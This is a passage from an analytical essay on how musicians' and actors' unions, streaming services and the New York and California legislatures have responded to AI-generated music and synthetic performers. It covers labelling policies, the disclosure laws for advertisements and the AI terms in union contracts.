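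The two campaigns would help different people. AFM members who played on major-label records stand to gain from a licensing market for AI training, so they have a reason to want the AI companies to succeed and pay. An independent musician with no major-label recordings gains nothing from such a market and still has to compete with AI-generated music. *We Need a Union*, a petition by Kevin Ray of Indie Musicians of America, demands that the AFM fight for independents too in the 2026 talks, and says that the union has excluded them in the past. Some independents now object to the recording musicians' contract, whereas in the 1950s the recording musicians complained that their union had sold them out to everyone else.

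### What the music services did

None of the services has adopted the whole of either list, but several have gone further than the AFM asked:

- **Bandcamp**, where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI on January 13, 2026. Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* notes that it may remove a track on suspicion alone.
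- **Deezer**, a French streaming service, began detecting AI tracks in January 2025 and labeling them that June. It keeps them out of its recommendations, and in October 2026 it promised a switch, due by the end of the year, that hides them from a user's searches as well.
- **Spotify** announced an "AI Persona" badge in August 2026 for artist profiles that don't represent a real person. It leaves those profiles out of its recommendations by default.
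- **The record companies' trade bodies**, the RIAA and IFPI, proposed two voluntary labels on July 10, 2026, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", for any service that wants to show them.

Bandcamp justified its ban as a way to prevent deception. It wants fans to have "confidence that the music they find on Bandcamp was created by humans" (quoted in Rolling Stone UK's *Bandcamp bans any music made with AI*). That is plausible for a shop whose customers often buy an album to support the person who made it. The ban applies only to Bandcamp, so anyone who wants generated music can go elsewhere. If every large service did the same, as United Musicians and Allied Workers wants, listeners who like generated music would have few places left to find it.

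Spotify's badge is about who the artist is, not how they made the music. Spotify said that listeners dislike learning that a seemingly human artist's persona was generated by AI. The best-known case was the Velvet Sundown, a band that had around a million monthly listeners in 2025 and turned out not to exist. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) covers the policy and that episode. According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), artists can declare their own status, and Spotify also reviews profiles and applies badges, which artists may appeal. Information about how a song was made belongs in separate, voluntary credits. So a real person who generates every note can avoid the badge, while a guitarist who performs behind an invented name and a generated face might get one and lose their place in the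 recommendations.

The badge alone is like the printed word "oleomargarine" on a tub. Leaving badged artists out of recommendations is closer to the pink dye, because it also keeps them from listeners who wouldn't have minded. Deezer's planned switch seems better designed, because listeners who object can use it without deciding for everyone else. But Deezer already excludes AI tracks from everyone's recommendations, however the switch is set.

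Accounts differ on what the trade bodies' "AI-Generated" label covers. ArtistDirect's *RIAA and IFPI Launch Voluntary AI-Labeling System for Music Tracks* (2026) says that it covers tracks made entirely by AI from a text prompt. ArtistDirect's *Global Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026) says that it also covers songs in which a machine supplies the lead vocal or the main instrumental part. A song by a human band with an AI-generated lead vocal would get the label only under the second definition. Record companies benefit from a milder category for mostly human work, because they license music to AI companies and their own artists use AI tools.

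### Many uploads, few listeners, a lot of bots

AI music makes up a large share of uploads but a tiny share of streams. In April 2026 Deezer counted about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 44 percent of its uploads. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that they had passed half for the first time by July. Wendel (2026), in the Deezer press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, put the number at nearly 90,000 a day in October. Apple Music has said that more than a third of its uploads are entirely AI. On Deezer, these tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of streams.

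Deezer says that up to 85 percent of the streams of fully generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the share was 85 percent, people listening to AI music accounted for between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams on the service. Deezer doesn't recommend these tracks, which reduces how often people hear them, so demand may well be higher elsewhere.

The fraud works because streaming services generally divide a pool of money in proportion to plays. Suppose a service has $1 million to divide among 100 million plays, or one cent per play. A fraudster who adds a million fake plays takes about $9,900, and every honest musician's income from the service falls by about 1 percent. Spreading the fake plays across 10,000 songs, at a hundred plays each, avoids the suspicion that a million plays of one unknown song would raise, and AI makes it cheap to produce that many songs.

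Fake plays harm musicians whether or not the music is artificial. Bots playing a person's recording of rain would take the same money out of the royalty pool. The direct remedy is to find the bots and refuse to pay for their plays, which Deezer says it does when it detects manipulation. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations does little to stop bots, because they can play a track without it being recommended.

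Spotify's figures mix spam and AI music, which are different problems. In October 2026, Spotify said it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks", according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026). *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) dates the deletions to earlier in 2026, but Spotify had already announced over 75 million in September 2025, so the figure may be old. Houghton also reports that Spotify has kept 50 million AI tracks out of its recommendations.

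The claim that AI threatens musicians' livelihoods is therefore still mostly a forecast, at least for streaming. CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect songwriters' royalties, commissioned a study that estimates nearly a quarter of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. CISAC has a stake in this estimate because its members depend on those revenues, and Deezer's figures suggest that AI music would need many more listeners within two years for the forecast to come true. Musicians could also lose work that doesn't appear in streaming data, such as background music for advertisements.

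### Whether listeners are fooled, and whether they mind

The deception claim is much stronger than it was in 1930. In a 2025 survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI songs from human ones in a blind test with two AI songs and one human one. If passing meant getting all three right, one in eight people would have passed by guessing at random, so the listeners did worse than chance. The most likely explanation is that people assume a song is human unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

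The 2026 survey, of 9,000 people in eight countries, found that 80 percent want labels on both fully generated and AI-assisted music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74 percent of streaming users don't think they have fully generated tracks in their playlists, "but 57% of people actually do". The 57 percent comes from a different group, about 53,000 subscribers who joined Deezer in October from other services, and one AI track in a library of thousands was enough to count. Still, if the two groups were alike, at least 31 percent of users would be wrong about their own playlists.

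Deezer has a stake in these findings because it advertises its labels and sells its detection software to other companies, but it also published results that are awkward for a campaign against AI music. Only 41 percent of streaming users would filter out fully AI-generated tracks, down from 45 percent a year earlier, and 61 percent would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Opinions also vary by use, with 54 percent finding it unacceptable for a favorite artist to create a whole track using AI with little human involvement and 45 percent accepting AI for producing, mixing or mastering.

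Most listeners say they want to know when music is AI-generated, and a large minority say they would act on the information. But answering a pollster takes little effort, as mailing a coupon to the Music Defense League did. Deezer will soon have better evidence of what listeners will do, because its subscribers will be able to remove AI music from their search results without giving up anything else, a choice cinema audiences in 1930 never had. If Deezer publishes how many subscribers do so, that figure will be more useful than another survey.

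## Actors and the laws on synthetic performers in advertisements

The music services chose their own labels, but in advertising the actors' union SAG-AFTRA persuaded two state legislatures to require labels for synthetic performers, New York's in 2025 and California's in 2026. California's bill went through seven committees in seven months, and the records show what each side asked for, what it got, and which arguments ended up in the law.

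### What New York requires

Governor Hochul signed S.8420-A on December 11, 2025, and it took effect six months later. Under the New York State Senate's text, a figure counts as synthetic only if it matches no identifiable performer and someone made or altered it with "generative artificial intelligence or a software algorithm", intending it to look like a human performance. Read literally, "software algorithm" includes the computer animation that studios used long before 2022, as long as the result is meant to pass for a person.

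The duty to disclose applies only to a business that creates an advertisement for what it sells, and only if the business has "actual knowledge" that the advertisement includes a synthetic performer. A shop owner whose agency used a generated face without mentioning it has no duty to disclose it. That is fair to the shop owner, but it also gives advertisers a reason not to ask.

The fines are $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but legislators did not settle whether a commercial that airs 500 times counts as one violation or 500. A national brand would hardly notice a single fine, but 500 violations would cost it nearly $2.5 million.

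The law exempts advertisements for films, television programs and video games if the synthetic performer appears in the advertisement as it does in the work. It also exempts audio advertisements, and the newspapers, stations and streaming services that carry someone else's commercial. Finally, it exempts advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. This exemption makes sense for viewers, who still see the person who gave the performance, but it doesn't help the actor who would otherwise have dubbed the commercial into Spanish. A union writing the law only to protect jobs would probably have left it out.

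### Tilly Norwood goes to Sacramento

The more famous case of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", prompted California's bill. In 2025 a production company's founder presented her as the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), a talent agency signed her and *The New York Times* profiled her. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was "not an actor" but a program trained on performers' work without permission or pay.

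Senator Angelique Ashby introduced SB 1050 in February 2026, with SAG-AFTRA as its sponsor, the California term for an organization that proposes a bill and lobbies for it. Norwood's creator wanted film roles for her, but SB 1050 does not apply to films and, like New York's law, exempts their trailers. The union's contract with the studios covers films and requires the studios to bargain before they use a synthetic performer.

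The bill's real targets were figures like Lil' Miquela, an invented Californian who has 2.4 million followers and has modeled for Calvin Klein and Prada. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) quotes a press estimate that she makes about $73,920 a post. She first appeared in 2016, before generative AI could have produced her convincingly, so advertisers were using invented people well before the technology that alarmed the actors.

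Ashby wrote in her statement to the committees that the lack of disclosure "threatens California's entertainment workforce and enables the continued deception of consumers".

### Voices out, voices back in

The first version of SB 1050 covered any kind of advertisement and any "human-like" figure or voice. In April, Ashby agreed to exclude audio-only advertisements, as New York had, but on June 11 she amended the bill to cover them again. The Assembly committee's paper mentions this change in connection with a companion bill on health advertising. The amendments brought SB 1050 closer to that bill.

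Voice actors had good reason to want the change. At a June 23 hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2026), Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors said that a national radio network had replaced the voice talent on more than 100 stations with generated voices. He said that people who listen to podcasts on their phones "have no idea if they're listening to a human or synthetic voice".

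The California Broadcasters Association replied that local radio spots run for 15 to 30 seconds and that a station has no screen to show a notice on while the message plays. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor was unconvinced, saying that her own campaign advertisements end with a rushed line about who paid for them and that saying "AI generated" would take a second.

The law requires a little more than that, since the wording has to be close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". Even the shorter version takes about two seconds to read aloud, or an eighth of a 15-second spot. That is a real but not ruinous cost to a small station's customers. TechNet, the technology industry lobby group that led the opposition, argued in August that concern about synthetic performers was "at its weakest" in audio, but gave no reason.

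The two states probably reached different answers because different people were involved. Broadcasters in New York helped write the state's law. In California, a voice actor testified in person, and several legislators complimented him on his voice before they voted for the bill.

### Should a label depend on deception?

The opponents mainly asked for a materiality standard. In a letter of June 8, TechNet (2026) and its allies proposed requiring advertisers to label an ad only where the synthetic performer was "likely to deceive a reasonable consumer regarding a material claim" about the product. Their examples of performers that should not need a label were blurry generated figures in the background and a generated hand that models the product accurately. They argued that if labels appear on everything, people will learn to ignore the ones that matter.

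The examples are good, but with the proposed amendment the bill would have added almost nothing to existing law. California's False Advertising Law already forbids misleading statements in advertisements, so a prosecutor who could prove that a commercial was likely to deceive buyers about a material claim would not need a labeling rule. TechNet's assurance that the change "does not weaken the bill's core purpose" is hard to accept.

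The union's side had trouble explaining what viewers were deceived about. At the June 16 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the union's lobbyist, Shane Gusman, described an acne cream commercial with a generated teenager, whose before-and-after pictures showed a miraculous recovery. Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, called this a great example. She said her members would probably not oppose the bill if it covered only synthetic performers testifying to things that never happened to them.

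A law limited to testimonials would have rested on a strong claim that viewers were being deceived, and the two sides could apparently have agreed on it. But the union wanted a broader law. It told both committees that "people deserve to know who is selling to them", claiming a right to information whether or not an ad misleads anyone about the product.

Assemblymember Carl DeMaio, a Republican, asked what harm a fictitious character could do. He suggested that the actors' union might just want its people to get work, and said "if that's the purpose, let's just simply state it as such". "We are protecting our artists," Gusman replied. "There's no question." But he added that the union would not be there without a benefit to consumers as well.

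The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, gave the best answer to DeMaio. Her 11-year-old son watches commercials with her and calls out which ones are AI, and she said she did not want to live in a world where he can't tell. She voted for the bill and has no acting career to protect. Her argument would hold even if every actor in California had a secure job. It is less clear that it justifies a legal duty, because many parents might share her discomfort and still buy the advertised products.

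Neither side brought much evidence. The two committee papers on SB 1050 cite no survey or experiment showing that shoppers mistake synthetic performers for real people, or that they would buy differently if they knew. The papers rely mostly on press articles about how realistic synthetic performers have become. TechNet says in its letter that courts have recognized label fatigue, but it doesn't name any.

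The advertisers unintentionally supplied one piece of evidence that the label is material to customers. Amanda Anderson, who handles government relations for the advertising agencies' trade body, the 4As, warned in 2025 that a similar New York bill would force agencies to make separate New York versions of national campaigns. An agency could avoid this expense by putting the label on the national version. If it would rather pay for two versions, it presumably expects the label to put off some customers in the other 49 states. Clutter and legal caution may explain part of that reluctance, but the rest seems to come from a belief that the label would affect customers' choices.

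### The word "prominently"

Legislators rejected the materiality standard and instead limited the law to advertisements that "prominently" include a synthetic performer. At the June 16 hearing, witnesses disagreed about whether the bill contained that word. Robert Boykin of TechNet complained that it had recently been removed, while Patack complained that it was new and unclear. She asked whether a stadium full of generated people would count as prominent because it filled the screen, even with human actors in front.

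The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), answers with a definition. A synthetic performer is prominent if it does any of these things:

- It appears in the foreground and demonstrates or illustrates the product or service.
- It delivers the narration or commercial message, on or off camera.
- It illustrates or reacts to that narration or message.

TechNet still objected that almost any figure "illustrates" something. It has a point about the third item, which would seem to require a label for a generated crowd that cheers when the announcer names a beer. But an advertiser can apply the definition by watching its own commercial, whereas under the materiality standard it would have had to guess what a reasonable consumer would believe.

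The definition is also worded much like the part of SAG-AFTRA's contract for commercials that separates principal performers from background extras, who earn less. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said when the bill became law that SAG-AFTRA "was proud to help craft the language". An advertiser must therefore label a synthetic performer in roughly the cases where it would have had to pay a human as a principal.

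This does not make the definition wrong for consumers, because viewers might also believe what the figures in those roles say. But someone who began with the viewer would probably have asked what the figure claims, as Patack did, rather than where it stands in the frame, which matters more to a casting director.

The opponents won several narrower changes. Ashby limited the bill to generative AI. The first version had covered any "computational techniques," which might have included color correction. She also exempted accessibility features such as sign-language overlays and dropped a rule that the notice appear close to the performer. TechNet had complained that this rule forced 55 characters of text onto every advertisement, though the bill's alternative wording was only 30 characters. Stations and platforms have no duty until someone serves them with a court order against a particular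 commercial.

Limiting the label requirement to generative AI is easy to defend because it spares ordinary editing tools, but it also means that an invented person whom animators built by hand needs no label in California, however many viewers take her for real. If deception were the only concern, the tool used to make her would not matter. The limit suited the opponents, who use the older tools every day, and it did the union little harm, because computer animation also takes a lot of paid human work.

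The laws now differ in these ways:

| | New York S.8420-A | California SB 1050 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Generative AI or any "software algorithm" | Generative AI only |
| When the advertiser owes a label | Whenever it knows that a synthetic performer appears | When a realistic synthetic performer appears "prominently" |
| Audio-only advertisements | Exempt | Covered |
| AI used only for translation | Exempt | Exempt, as are accessibility features |
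| Penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Who can sue | Not specified | Public prosecutors, and customers who lost money |

### The fear of lawsuits

The advertisers cared as much about enforcement, the last row of the table, as about materiality. California's law is enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets both prosecutors and private plaintiffs sue. Boykin told the committee that a single inadvertent error could bring private lawsuits and penalties for every showing of an advertisement, with no upper limit.

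This confused enforcement by prosecutors with private lawsuits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's paper, only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties under that law. A private plaintiff can get a court order stopping the commercial and recover any money lost. The Assembly committee expected prosecutors to bring nearly all the cases, because a private plaintiff must show that the unfair practice cost them money, and it is hard to see what a viewer loses by not knowing that the woman in an insurance commercial is AI-generated.

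The fear of accumulating penalties is more reasonable. At $2,500 each, 1,000 violations would come to $2.5 million, and an online campaign can pass 1,000 showings within minutes. Judges must consider how serious and willful the misconduct was, which should protect a careless bakery but does little to reassure a company deciding in advance what to label. TechNet proposed a cap of $25,000, the maximum for ten violations, and 30 days to fix a mistake before anyone could sue. The cap was too low to worry a national advertiser, but legislators could have accepted the 30-day period without much harm to the law's purpose.

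Anderson also objected that the union's 2025 contract for commercials already dealt with synthetic performers and that a statute would upset that compromise. But the contract binds only the companies that signed it, while the laws also bind the non-union producers who undercut them. This helps consumers, who see both kinds of commercial, and the union, whose members lose work to the cheaper producers.

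In the final votes, the Assembly passed the bill by 66 to 7 and the Senate agreed to the changes by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026). Even the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank unsympathetic to unions, had called the bill a careful approach that builds on existing advertising law in *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026).

### Why the statute leaves out the workers

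Forcing an advertiser to print a notice is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. The leading case concerned an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer, who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but left out that they would still owe court costs. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission.

Under *Zauderer*, a state may make advertisers add "purely factual and uncontroversial information" if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A state that restricts truthful advertising must meet the harder test of *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a substantial interest and a rule carefully designed to serve it.

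Each side relied on the legal test that favored its position. Patack told the Assembly that the bill limited commercial speech and so had to go no further than necessary. A rule that covers advertisements that mislead nobody would have trouble passing this stricter test. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff relied on *Zauderer* for the label, though they borrowed the phrase "substantial interest" from the stricter test. They concluded, for two reasons, that California probably had such an interest.

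Their first reason was that a synthetic performer can show a "visual flawlessness" that no real body has, which may itself be deceptive. This is convincing for makeup and clothing ads but weaker for insurance ads. It also applies equally to retouched photographs of real models, which don't need a label.

The second reason was that buyers may want to consider whether a company uses human actors. No doubt some do, but that interest is not about deception, and courts have disagreed over whether it is enough to justify requiring disclosure. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Regulators had found no significant difference in the milk, and the judges held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify compelling even an accurate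 statement.

Other appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have since been more willing to uphold disclosure laws. New York's law is therefore probably more vulnerable to a legal challenge than SB 1050, though the milk case would not help an advertiser who uses a generated face to show an acne cream working.

The constitutional test explains why the statute gives different reasons from the speeches about it. SB 1050 opens with findings that consumers have "a substantial interest in knowing" about synthetic performers, that disclosure is necessary to prevent deception, and that the notice is a "purely factual commercial disclosure", which is almost the Supreme Court's wording. The findings include nothing about the workforce, which Ashby's statement had put first. Lawyers defending the law will need the deception claim because *Zauderer* concerns what audiences are told,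 and citing a wish to preserve actors' jobs would invite a lawsuit.

Protecting workers returned to the public case for the bill once it was signed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 16, 2026, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. The headline of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026) mentions workers before disclosures, though Newsom's statement begins with Californians' right to know "when the person selling them something isn't a person at all". Friedlander had used almost the same words at the June hearing.

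Ashby went further and wrongly praised the law for "disallowing AI to replace real people". The law lets any company replace its whole cast if it includes the notice, and Gusman had told the Assembly that the union was not trying to outlaw AI advertisements.

### Three New York bills and a fake doctor

SAG-AFTRA's other bills offer a rough test of whether the consumer argument made the difference. In May 2024 the union went to Albany with film directors, writers and stage crews to support three New York bills, according to SAG-AFTRA. Each rested mainly on one of the three claims:

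- **Consent:** S.7676 concerned contracts that let an employer use a digital replica in place of a person's work. It required informed consent and a lawyer or union to represent the performer.
- **Livelihood:** S.7422 would have denied New York's film tax credit to productions that used AI in a way that displaced workers.
- **Deception:** S.6859 was the earlier version of the advertising label.

The consent bill became law at the end of 2024. The label and tax-credit bills both failed in that session. Legislators reintroduced the label bill in 2025, and it became law. The tax-credit bill seems not to have become law since.

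Legislators accept arguments about jobs as well as arguments about consent and consumers. New York's film tax credit exists to support jobs, and SAG-AFTRA said in 2023 that the bill would ensure that the credit "remains a jobs program". The state was by then offering up to $700 million a year to attract productions, so its legislators will help film workers without a consumer argument.

The tax-credit bill had other disadvantages. Producers can film in New Jersey or Georgia if they dislike the conditions on New York's credit, but advertisers can't easily avoid New York's viewers. Displacement is also hard to prove. If a studio generates a street scene that it would otherwise have cut from the script, it has displaced nobody, but an official reading the budget could not distinguish that scene from one that would have employed 50 extras. Requiring a label costs the state almost nothing and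 doesn't involve that judgment.

In California, by contrast, SB 1146 would have required a disclaimer on health advertisements in which a digital replica or synthetic performer poses as a licensed medical professional. The California Medical Association, which lobbies for doctors, sponsored the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1146 (Gonzalez)* (2026) described the spread of AI-generated content in which medical professionals, "both fake and real", promote dubious products.

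The consumer argument for SB 1146 is much stronger than the one for SB 1050, because a fake doctor misleads people about expertise, and a person who believes one may swallow something harmful. The Senate passed SB 1146 by 36 to 0, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it back on August 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). The committee approved SB 1050 by 12 to 1 the same day.

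Committee members may have thought that one labeling law was enough. An earlier draft of SB 1050 left health advertisements to SB 1146, but the final text has no such clause, so an advertisement in which an invented doctor promotes pills now needs the label SB 1050 requires. An advertisement with a copy of a real doctor does not, though California already requires consent to use a real person's likeness to sell things. Whatever the committee's reasons, the bill backed by the actors' union passed, while the one with the better consumer argument failed.

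Arguments about jobs also won votes for the consumer bill. At the June 23 hearing, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who said the industry was one of the most important in his district, spoke mostly about protecting workers. Sade Elhawary said "everything we can do to protect workers" was important in this case. The vice chair, Tom Lackey, talked only about the public's wish to tell human talent from "techno talent", and he also voted for the bill. The First Amendment made a consumer argument nearly necessary for a compulsory label, but SB 1146 shows that such an argument was not enough.

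### Enforcement, and the threat from Washington

No penalty under New York's law seems to have become public by early December 2026, six months after it took effect. Advertisers may be complying, or nobody may be checking. The act does not assign enforcement to any official, though the attorney general can presumably take it on. New York's first margarine law did not assign enforcement to anyone either. Enforcers would also have to find a commercial and prove both that the face in it is generated and that the advertiser knew.

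The second of these tasks should get easier. Since August 2, 2026, another California law has required the makers of widely used AI generators to embed hidden provenance data in the pictures, video and audio the generators produce, and to offer a free tool that detects the data. An official who suspected that a commercial contained AI-generated material could run it through these tools, although finding no data would prove little if the advertiser had used a small or foreign generator.

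SB 1050 sets no effective date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. Law firms are already preparing clients for it. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, advise companies to keep a searchable inventory of generated material and to rewrite their contracts with suppliers and influencers. These preparations may be the laws' most useful short-term effect, because an advertiser that has asked its agency about synthetic performers can no longer claim in New York that it didn't know about them.

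The federal government may stop the states before any of this is tested. On the day Hochul signed the New York law, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, including laws that force companies that develop or deploy AI to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. An advertiser that uses a generated spokeswoman might well count as deploying AI, so the dispute over *Zauderer* could return with the federal government on the advertisers' side.

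An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court, an agency with the necessary powers, or Congress to do that. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In September 2026 Jablon and Malouf were still telling clients to expect more state laws, which suggests they were not counting on a federal override.

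If Congress does override state AI laws, the effect on actors will depend heavily on which laws it exempts. The ban proposed in 2025 would have spared general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Under a similar override, prosecutors could still use a general ban on false advertising to pursue the acne commercial. SB 1050 probably would not survive, because Ashby limited it to generative AI at the opponents' request.

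## Actors' and screenwriters' contracts with the studios

A union contract can openly state that its purpose is to keep people in work, which SB 1050's findings left out. Because the companies agree to the contract, nobody has to satisfy the First Amendment or prove that anyone has deceived an audience.

American labor law requires an employer to bargain over pay and working conditions with the union that represents its workers. The big studios and streaming services bargain jointly through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). An arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides accept, settles disputes about the resulting contract. Studios that agreed among themselves to avoid a cheap technology would risk an antitrust suit, but courts have largely exempted terms that employers reach by bargaining with a union from antitrust law. If talks fail, the union can threaten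 to strike, which lobbyists in Sacramento cannot do.

### A machine is not a writer

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts and that nobody would train AI on members' work. The studios offered annual meetings about technology. The writers began a 148-day strike on May 2. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, went on strike in July, with AI among its main disputes, and settled in November.

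Under the writers' settlement, AI is not a "writer" and the text it produces is not "literary material". In Abbott's terms, this is a claim to jurisdiction. The definitions also determine who gets paid, because the contract ties minimum fees, screen credit and residuals (payments for the continued showing of a film or episode) to those two terms.

Suppose a streaming service generates a script for a one-hour drama and hires a writer to make it filmable:

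1. The service must tell her that a machine wrote the draft.
2. It must pay her for writing a script. If a human had written the draft, it could have hired her for a rewrite, which has a lower minimum.
3. She need not share her credit with the program, whereas a human who wrote the first draft would usually have a claim to some of it.
4. Her residuals follow her credit. Under the agreement that the WGA (2026) reached with the studios, the base for calculating them on an hour-long streaming episode is $30,398 for story and script together and $21,058 for the script alone. If a human had earned the story credit, she would get the smaller base.

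Until 2026, a writer with only a script credit got the smaller base even if nobody held the story credit. Now she gets the full base unless another writer holds the story credit, and a program does not count as a writer. The change probably had little to do with AI, but it removes one way a machine-made story could have cost a writer money.

The 2026 agreement sets a new minimum of $57,500 for replacing substantially all of an existing screenplay on a high-budget film, well below the minimum for writing one from scratch. Without the 2023 definitions, a studio could have generated a poor draft with AI for almost nothing and paid a writer the rewriting rate to replace it.

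The definitions remove that saving, but they don't require a studio to hire as many writers as before. The guild's staffing rules do more to protect the number of jobs. On many streaming dramas, studios must employ at least two writers, besides the head writer, for up to 20 weeks of production, even if software could do their work. The 2026 agreement extends this rule to shows whose writing and filming overlap by up to three weeks.

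The disclosure duty requires studios to inform the writer, not the audience. The credit rule may even leave viewers knowing less, because a person who takes over a generated script can receive sole credit, with no indication on screen of how the script began. Writers may also use AI themselves if the studio consents, again without any notice to viewers. If the WGA had been worried mainly about deception, it would have asked for a notice in the credits. Its concern was its members' pay and credit, and it was open about that.

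### What a synthetic performer costs in a commercial

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract puts a price on synthetic performers. The union negotiated it with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. The contract runs for three years from April 1, 2025. In the text SAG-AFTRA (2025) published, both sides acknowledge that the word "performer" "has always referred only to humans". An advertiser may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy", a restriction that makes the livelihood claim explicit.

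If a commercial has at least one human in a principal role on camera, the advertiser owes 1.5 session fees for each synthetic performer, plus benefit contributions. A session fee is the minimum pay for a day's work. The money goes to the union's health and retirement plans, not to particular actors, much as Petrillo's trust funds paid musicians who had not played on the records.

SAG-AFTRA has said these terms remove the economic advantage of using synthetics. Whether they do depends on an awkwardly worded clause. On a narrow reading, the advertiser pays the 1.5 session fees plus a percentage contribution, calculated on those fees and on the use fees a human would have earned when the commercial was shown. On a broad reading, it also pays the use fees themselves.

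At current rates, the narrow and broad readings differ by $10,000 for a synthetic performer used on streaming platforms for a year. The on-camera session fee was $783.10 under the previous contract, and the raises of 5 and 4 percent listed in a summary by SAG-AFTRA (2025) bring it to about $855. A year's streaming use costs another $10,000, and advertisers that bargain through the committee contribute 19.95 percent of pay to the benefit plans. A human in one role therefore costs about $13,021. For a synthetic performer, the narrow reading requires 1.5 session fees, or about $1,283, plus a contribution of about $2,251 calculated on that sum and the $10,000 use fee, for a total of about $3,534. The broad reading also requires the use fee itself, which brings the total to about $13,534.

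| Streaming use | Human actor | Synthetic, narrow reading | Synthetic, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $2,585 | $1,798 | $3,098 |
| 13 weeks | $5,104 | $2,217 | $5,617 |
| 52 weeks | $13,021 | $3,533 | $13,533 |

These figures do not account for holding fees, which advertisers pay to keep a commercial available, or for the rules that let advertisers count some payments toward others. They also leave out makeup, travel and studio time, which an AI-generated performer does not need.

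At least for a commercial that runs for a year, the union's statement is roughly right if the contract is read broadly but badly wrong if it is read narrowly. The narrow reading fits the rest of the contract better, because an advertiser who breaks the rule against using synthetic performers to save money must pay the plans everything a human would have earned, including use fees. That penalty would make little sense if every advertiser already paid those fees.

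The penalty is also too small to deter advertisers. If the union proves that an advertiser used a synthetic performer to save money, the advertiser pays only about what an actor would have cost, and otherwise it keeps the saving. That motive is hard to prove because an agency can nearly always give a creative reason for its choice.

For commercials with no humans, the advertiser and the union must bargain in good faith over the contribution, "if any". An agency that hires no actors might therefore negotiate the charge down to nothing, while one that hires a single actor to appear with three generated ones owes a fixed charge for all three. Petrillo's television fee had a similar flaw.

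The contract protects identifiable people much better. A digital replica of a real actor costs 1.5 session fees plus full use and holding fees, all paid to that actor. An advertiser who generates a new face by typing an actor's name or uploading her photograph needs her consent and owes her at least one session fee. These terms serve the consent claim well, but on the narrow reading they also make a face not based on any identifiable person the cheapest option.

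### The Tilly tax

SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract was due to expire in June 2026, and the union was expected to ask the studios for a stronger rule, under which any production that used a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. People called the proposal the "Tilly tax", after the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood.

The demand failed. Two studio sources told TheWrap, for its article *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, that it was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The studios have long resisted contract terms for technology that nobody is using yet, and this helped cause the 2023 impasse.

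The studios' reason isn't very convincing. A tax on something they never did would have cost them nothing, so they must have put some value on keeping the option open. A better argument was that a full tax would also have applied to a synthetic that did something no human could do and so took nobody's job. The union would have given something up too, because a studio that paid the tax could have used synthetics without explaining itself to anyone.

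### "Significant additional value"

SAG-AFTRA and the studios announced a deal on May 2, before the old contract expired. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reported that the studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agreed to conditions on any "synthetic", the contract's new word for a synthetic performer.

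Under the deal summarized in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play must notify the union and bargain over it on a strict schedule. The producer must show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to the picture. If they can't agree, the union may take the case to an arbitrator and seek damages. These can exceed what a human would have earned, which fixes the weakness in the commercials contract.

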